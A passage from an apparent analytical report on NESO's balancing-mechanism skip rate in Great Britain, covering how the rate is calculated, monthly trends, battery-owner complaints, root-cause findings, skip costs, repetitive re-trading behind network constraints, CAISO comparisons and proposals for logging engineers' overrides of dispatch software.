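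One recommendation is to update backup systems. Another is to audit "grey IT", tools such as spreadsheets that staff maintain outside the IT department's control. This audit could help with fallback planning, because engineers may depend on a spreadsheet that nobody has backed up.

None of the recommendations' titles mentions drills or manual dispatch during an outage, though the human factors plan could include both. NESO could use part of the freed time for simulator practice. It has some time to arrange this before the roles change, because the review of scheduling and dispatch roles will take another two or three years to implement fully.

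## Measuring how often operators depart from the cheapest dispatch

A drill shows how one crew copes on one simulated evening, so assessing months of ordinary dispatch requires operating data. In Great Britain, the best-known measure is NESO's skip rate, the share of balancing energy for which the control room passed over a cheaper option. A skip does not prove that a person rejected the software's advice, because the software may have selected the more expensive unit.

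### How NESO calculates the rate

In the Balancing Mechanism, an offer is a price for raising output or charging less, and a bid is a price for lowering output or charging more. NESO calculates the rate for every five-minute period, separately for offers and bids:

1. Leave out energy that engineers could not have used in time.
2. Add up the energy that the control room accepted for balancing. This is the amount required.
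3. Sort the available energy by price. The cheapest energy that would meet the requirement is "in merit".
4. Count any in-merit energy that the control room did not accept as skipped, and divide it by the amount required.

NESO illustrates this with 11 blocks of 1 MWh, numbered from cheapest to dearest. The control room accepts blocks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9, so it needed 5 MWh, and blocks 1 to 5 were in merit. It skipped blocks 3 and 4:

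*2 MWh skipped ÷ 5 MWh required = 40%*

Now suppose block 3 came from a unit that was already providing mandatory frequency response, a service that NESO can require from large generators. Suppose also that the control room accepted one of the dearer blocks only to get a unit into position for that service. Leaving out both blocks reduces the requirement to 4 MWh. Blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5 are then in merit, and the control room skipped only block 4:

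*1 MWh skipped ÷ 4 MWh required = 25%*

The engineers did exactly the same thing in both calculations. NESO applies its exclusions in stages, and the totals it presented in January 2026 show how much they change the result:

| Stage | What NESO also leaves out | Accepted, GWh | Skipped, GWh | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22,600 | 14,500 | 64% |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms | 22,600 | 12,200 | 54% |
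| 2 | Units that need many hours' notice, and energy behind network constraints | 12,300 | 6,600 | 54% |
| 3 | Other actions tagged as meeting a system need | 8,900 | 4,300 | 48% |
| 4 | Energy that would reverse an earlier instruction | 8,900 | 4,200 | 47% |
| 5 | Units that need 31 minutes' notice or more | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 6 | Units providing mandatory frequency response or moving into position for it | 3,800 | 1,400 | 37% |

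The headline rate uses stage 5, which covers only about 22% of the energy that the control room accepted.

Good software can create skips because it plans more than five minutes ahead. For example, a power station might be cheap from 17:30 to 18:00 but expensive in the half-hours on either side. It has to start ramping up before 17:30 to reach full output by then, and it ramps down after 18:00. Buying a little expensive energy at both ends may still give the lowest total cost, but the skip rate is calculated separately for each five-minute period, so it may show a cheaper battery as skipped.

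An override can also lower the skip rate, for example when the software recommends an expensive battery and the engineer replaces it with a cheaper one.

### The record since January 2025

The monthly figures below come from *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) and two NESO reports published in 2026, *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* and *Incentives July 2026 Report*.

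| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 43% | 31% |
| February | 41% | 29% |
| March | 38% | 30% |
| April | 42% | 31% |
| May | 39% | 30% |
| June | 38% | 35% |
| July | 42% | 39% |

The skip rate was 36% in August 2025, according to NESO, and 32% in December, according to Dyke. NESO credits the fall during 2025 to the Open Balancing Platform and to tools that show engineers the rate in near real time and alert them to the units they should use next. This explanation is plausible, but NESO made several changes at once and had no control group, so the figures cannot show how much each change helped.

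Most of the improvement had disappeared by July 2026. A change in the method may explain this. Kirk Wilson and colleagues listed four changes planned for the summer. The first would bring in the new battery data from GC0166 on 25 June, and the others would leave out units with reserve contracts and change how wind and solar offers are treated.

This is unlikely to have caused the rise in June, because only six days of the month remained from 25 June. If the rate had stayed at May's 30% until then, it would have had to average about 55% over those six days to bring the whole month to 35%. NESO still wrote in its July report, published on 25 August, that the method "will be updated" for GC0166.

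The weekly figures are further evidence that the change of method probably explains little of the summer's rise, and perhaps none of it. The skip rate for battery bids reached 47% in the week of 22 June, fell to 34% in the week of 1 July and rose to 55% in the week of 22 July. A permanent change of method would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Part of the rise from June to July came from a smaller denominator. The control room skipped 233 GWh in June and 241 GWh in July, an increase of only 3%. Meanwhile the energy it required for balancing fell from about 670 to 615 GWh. Had it stayed at 670 GWh, July's rate would have been 36% instead of 39%. (The text of the June report gives totals of 23 and 67 GWh, but its separate figures for bids and offers show that these are about ten times too small.)

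For June, NESO tentatively blamed difficult operating days, exceptional heat and demand above forecast. For July, it suggested that engineers had committed slower units early and kept batteries back for flexibility. When conditions changed, the batteries were cheaper than units already running, so they counted as skipped.

### Reconciling the battery figures

Published skip rates for batteries range from 38% to 94%, mostly because definitions differ. The industry's complaint began with the Electricity Storage Network, a trade group, whose open letter put the average skip rate for large batteries at 80% from November 2022 to May 2023. The system operator then hired the consultancy LCP Delta to develop a common method.

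LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024) found even higher rates, but for stage 3, which still includes units that need long notice. NESO's newer figures are for stage 5. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* gives half-yearly averages, and NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* compares the start and end of 2025.

| Source | Period | Battery skip rate |
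|---|---|---|
| LCP Delta, stage 3 | 2023 | 93% for offers, 94% for bids |
| LCP Delta, stage 3 | January to July 2024 | 83% for offers, 78% for bids |
| NESO | January and December 2025 | 47%, then 42% |
| ESS News | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | 49%, then 38% |
| NESO | June 2025 and June 2026 | 51%, then 40% |
| NESO | July 2025 and July 2026 | About 44% in both |

The fall from 93% to 44% therefore does not measure improvement. The figures from 2025 onwards are more comparable with each other. They show real progress until June 2026, but none between the two Julys.

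NESO publishes two skip rates for batteries for the same month. In July 2026 the control room skipped 116 GWh of battery bids. That was 44% of the 263 GWh of battery bids in merit (the "technology-specific" rate) and 30% of the bids in merit from all types of unit (the "relative-technology" rate). The second rate shows how much batteries contribute to the overall skip rate.

LCP Delta's earlier method, which resembled the industry's own calculations, counted every unused unit cheaper than the most expensive accepted one as skipped, even if the grid did not need that much energy. In the example with 11 blocks, the most expensive accepted block was number 9. Blocks 3, 4, 7 and 8 were cheaper but unused, so four of the eight cheaper blocks count as skipped. This gives a skip rate of 50% instead of 40% for the same dispatch. Modo Energy (2025) argues that stage 2 matters most for measuring battery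 skips. Using that stage would keep many more of the control room's choices in the calculation.

### The complaint that dispatch is getting worse

Battery owners argue that skips cost them income and make electricity more expensive for consumers. In September 2024, a group of developers including Zenobē, Eelpower, Harmony Energy and Field wrote to the government and the system operator to complain that the operator underused batteries even when they were the cheapest and fastest option (Green, 2024, *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints*).

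Two years later, Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reported that batteries offered more than twice as much energy from June to August as in the previous summer, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* (2026) reported that NESO accepted only 5% of in-merit battery offers in August, compared with 12% a year earlier, even though they were £35/MWh cheaper than gas.

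These percentages cannot use the same definition as NESO's, whose figures imply that it took 55% of in-merit battery offers in July. Modo Energy's rate also depends heavily on how much batteries offer. If they offer 100 MWh and NESO takes 12, the rate is 12%. If they offer 240 MWh and NESO still takes 12, the rate drops to 5%, although the control room has used the same amount of battery energy. Owners can still reasonably ask why NESO did not take more of the extra energy if it was £35 cheaper.

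NESO's figures look better when bids and offers are combined. The battery energy it took in merit order rose from 77 GWh in July 2025 to 208 GWh in July 2026, while the battery energy it skipped rose from 61 to 166 GWh. Most of the in-merit battery energy in July 2026 came from bids, which usually mean charging more or discharging less, so battery use could increase greatly even if acceptance of offers stayed flat.

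NESO gave its explanation before Modo Energy's September article, so it does not directly address the article's figures. In its July report, NESO acknowledged that the growth in battery activity had not yet reduced the energy it skipped. Dyke wrote earlier in the summer that NESO had already made most of the easy improvements, and that further progress would depend on deeper changes to systems, processes and methods.

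Some of the disagreement is about what should count as a good reason to skip a battery. Engineers may hold one back because they expect to need it later. NESO says this still counts as a skip, even at stage 6. One participant suggested that NESO instead buy more reserve in advance, so that the battery's owner would be paid for waiting.

### What the root-cause analysis found

In April 2026, NESO finished the main part of a study of why skips occur. The consultancy Baringa Partners supplied machine learning for the study. Workshops and an initial look at the data produced a list of possible causes. According to NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, the analysts then investigated 25 hypotheses, using more than 70 variables and over 8,000 combinations of causal models.

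They first measured whether each possible cause rose and fell with the skip rate. They then used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one variable help predict another. They also built predictive models and used more advanced causal methods to estimate what would happen if one factor changed while the others stayed the same.

| Effect | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Mandatory frequency response; contracts for quick, slow and balancing reserve; the division of units into zones |
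| Moderate | Wind forecast errors; advice from the older dispatch software; features of the new platform; failed data links; spare capacity held before the peak |
| Weak | Individual discretion; difficult system conditions; demand forecasts; ramp rates; large frequency deviations |

An effect that NESO labelled "strong" can be fairly small. NESO used the label for a change of more than two percentage points in the skip rate, more than 5% of the skipped or out-of-merit energy, or a correlation above 0.7. Where these measures disagreed, the analysts used their judgement.

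Zones can cause skips even when the engineer makes no mistake. If the advice sets the target 20 MW too low for the battery zone and 20 MW too high for another zone, an engineer who meets both targets exactly will still leave a cheaper battery unused. With frequency response and reserve contracts, by contrast, the measure counts a unit as available when NESO is deliberately keeping it for something else.

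The finding on individual discretion is the most relevant to human oversight. An anonymised analysis found a weak relationship between total experience and skips. The relationship was moderate for people with fewer shifts in the data, though NESO attaches "clear limitations" to this result and does not give its direction. This does not prove that inexperienced engineers skip more batteries, since someone with few recorded shifts might be new or might be a manager who occasionally covers a desk.

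Chance also has a larger effect on the average skip rates of engineers who have worked few shifts. If an engineer's skip rate typically varies by ten percentage points from shift to shift, an average over four shifts has a standard error of five points, compared with one point over 100 shifts. A couple of windy nights could make the engineer with four shifts look unusually good or bad.

Engineers may override the software often even when the measured effect of individual discretion is weak. If they all depart from its advice in the same way, perhaps because they had the same training, comparing engineers will reveal almost none of these departures.

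NESO describes the relationships it found as often "non-linear, intermittent or contradictory", and its attempt to model many causes together was inconclusive. Some ratings changed during the project. In January, NESO rated the volume of actions taken to create reserve as a moderate cause, but by April more detailed modelling suggested that the correlation was probably spurious. With over 420 variables, counting time-lagged versions, about 21 would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance, so it is worth repeating the analysis on new data, as NESO plans.

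NESO blamed difficult operating days and unexpected demand for what happened in June, but the study had found no measurable relationship between skips and either difficult conditions or demand forecasts. Both could be right if the heatwave was more extreme than anything in the study's data. NESO's explanation will remain untested until it extends the analysis to the summer.

### Cost, floor and target

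NESO estimates that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5% of what it spent on balancing energy in the Balancing Mechanism. It calculates this by subtracting the cost of the in-merit energy from the cost of the energy it accepted. If each block in the earlier example costs £10 times its number, the two totals are:

*Accepted: 10 + 20 + 50 + 60 + 90 = £230*

*In merit: 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = £150*

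The skips cost £80. If the control room had instead accepted blocks 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, the skip rate would still have been 40%, but the skips would have cost only £40. The rate measures how much energy is out of order but not how far out of order it is.

LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) independently repeated the calculation for January to September 2025 and got the same average as NESO, £2.95 million a month. LCP Delta considers the figure probably too high, because the method assumes perfect foresight and lets the same battery deliver energy repeatedly without running out. NESO found that limiting batteries to one full cycle a day would cut the estimate by about 25%, and a limit of two cycles by about 10%. However, the estimate leaves out actions taken for network reasons, which LCP Delta rates as a major omission.

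The net effect of skips on battery owners is unclear, despite their complaint. Over those nine months, skipped offers reduced batteries' income by about £6.5 million, but batteries also paid NESO about £8.4 million less for energy, largely because it accepted fewer of their bids. Their net income from the Balancing Mechanism was therefore about £2 million higher than it would have been without skips. Skips may still have reduced their profits, because without skips they might have bought that energy cheaply and sold it elsewhere for more.

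NESO could not bring the skip rate down to zero even with perfect decisions. In January 2026 it gave an indicative minimum of 21% or more, allowing for frequency response, ramp rates and the difference between price order and lowest total cost. The root-cause analysis later found that ramp rates alone had no measurable relationship with skips, so NESO may have to revise the estimate.

In *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, a letter of 19 February, Dyke (2026) set a target average skip rate of 30% for January to June. The result was 31%. Many participants had wanted batteries to reach the same skip rate as fossil fuel plants, but NESO decided against separate targets for each technology. The target was meant to apply only until GC0166 took effect, and the July report does not give a new one.

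A target for the skip rate could also encourage poor decisions. An engineer who would normally save a battery for the evening might use it at three o'clock to avoid a skip. Before setting the target, NESO acknowledged that a lower rate does not guarantee a lower cost.

### When price order makes balancing dearer

Dispatching in strict price order can raise costs behind a network constraint, for example on a windy day when Scotland produces more power than the lines to England can carry. A battery that NESO holds back keeps its energy and can sell it again. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re Trading Policy Paper* (2026) calls this "repetitive re-trading" and attributes it to ineffective market signals. Kirk Wilson and colleagues describe it as a rational response by owners, not malicious behaviour.

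Suppose a Scottish battery holds 25 MWh and repeatedly sells all of it for the next half-hour. It pays NESO £60/MWh to avoid delivering, and NESO buys the replacement from an English gas plant at £120/MWh. The net cost is £60/MWh, or £1,500 for the 25 MWh. NESO could instead pay a Scottish wind farm £50/MWh to reduce its output and buy the same replacement, for a total of £170/MWh, or £4,250.

| Choice | Cost in the first half-hour | Total after six half-hours |
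|---|---|---|
| Hold back the battery each time | £1,500 | £9,000 |
| Reduce the wind farm once and let the battery empty | £4,250 | £4,250 |

The battery is cheaper in each half-hour taken alone, but by the third half-hour it is the more expensive choice overall. The example assumes that the battery stays empty afterwards. If it recharged on surplus wind, it would temporarily relieve the constraint, but it could then start selling the energy again.

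NESO estimates that the practice added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025, while the skips in its cost estimate cost about £35 million a year. Following price order in this one situation may therefore have cost considerably more than all the skips in that estimate. An engineer who sees the problem and passes over the battery may save money, but NESO records that choice as a skip.

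The headline rate leaves out energy behind active constraints, so NESO has developed a separate measure for that energy. NESO groups units by the constraints around them and checks each group for cheaper unused options. In NESO's example, the control room accepts 9 MWh of bids behind three constraints and skips 2 MWh, a rate of 22%. Because this measure also uses five-minute periods, an engineer who deliberately breaks the re-trading cycle could still look inefficient.

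NESO considered 16 options with the industry. The main short-term proposal is to use generators before storage. A variant would still let NESO tell storage to charge, which could absorb more surplus wind but would leave some of the cycle in place. Other options would hold back each battery only once during a constraint, or pay storage in advance to be available. In August, NESO set out its case for a short-term operational response in *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026).

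Storage owners fear that this will go too far. Modo Energy estimates that replacement energy cost about £180 million between December 2024 and April 2026, but calculates that banning storage behind constraints from the Balancing Mechanism would leave only about £11 million of its benefit. In Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026), the Electricity Storage Network warned that developing this and other market reforms in isolation could undermine investors' confidence.

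NESO's latest consultation ran from 29 October to 26 November 2026, and NESO had not announced a decision by late November. If it adopts the generators-first rule, it should also adjust the constraint measure. Otherwise, engineers who follow the rule will increase the number of recorded skips.

### California counts the interventions themselves

California has no direct equivalent of the skip rate. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, which is independent of the control room, instead reports two kinds of operator action. One is exceptional dispatch, such as ordering a battery to hold its charge. The other is load adjustment, in which operators raise or lower the demand forecast before the market software runs.

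Both figures record something a person did, so they come closer to measuring overrides. Suppose the software forecasts demand of 30,000 MW and an operator adds 1,000 MW as a precaution before the evening. The software then schedules units in perfect price order to meet 31,000 MW. A British-style skip rate would not reflect the operator's 1,000 MW change to the schedule.

The monitor also separates exceptional dispatch energy that was cheap enough for the market to have bought anyway from energy that cost more than the market price. The second kind resembles what NESO calls out-of-merit energy. Its higher cost does not show that the operator was wrong, because the order may have protected a line or saved energy for a later need that the market software did not yet account for.

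Departures from the cheapest dispatch need to be counted separately for storage, because statistics based only on energy delivered would miss orders not to discharge. If an operator tells a 50 MW battery not to discharge for an hour, the order delivers 0 MWh but withholds 50 MWh from the market. A useful report would give the number of these orders, how long they lasted, how much energy they withheld and whether the grid later used that energy.

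The Californian and British figures cannot show which control room relies more on its software, because a load adjustment is an amount of power and a skip rate is a share of balancing energy. The number of interventions also does not show how many units they affect, since one adjustment can affect hundreds of units, while 50 small exceptional dispatches can affect one unit each.

### Data that would measure overrides directly

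To measure overrides, a control room has to compare the software's advice with the command that followed. NESO already publishes lists of in-merit units and the reasons for excluding others, but these do not show what the software advised. Suppose a control room recorded 1,000 decisions with these results:

| Response to advice | Kept price order | Skipped a cheaper unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
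| Engineer followed it | 640 | 260 | 900 |
| Engineer changed it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If every decision involves the same amount of energy, the skip rate is 30% and the override rate is 10%. Engineers changed the software's advice in only 40 of the 300 skips, so training them to follow it more closely could prevent at most those 40. The other 260 would need changes to the software, the zones or the way NESO counts skips.

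The decision log described earlier would link the advice to the final command. For bulk instructions, it should also record the target the engineer set and any units the engineer added or removed. NESO could publish these data without engineers' names, and after a delay to protect commercially sensitive information.

Anyone measuring overrides would also have to define what counts as one piece of advice. The national optimiser issues new advice every five minutes, but an engineer who keeps the same target for half an hour has not necessarily rejected six sets of it. One workable rule would be to count an override only if the advice appeared on the engineer's screen and the command differed from it by more than, say, 20 MW.

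The control room could then take a sample of cases, half in which engineers overrode the advice and half in which they accepted it, and rerun them with the information available at the time. For each case, it would compare overriding with accepting the advice, looking at the cost and the energy left in the batteries several hours later. Checking only the overrides would miss the occasions when an engineer should have intervened but did not.
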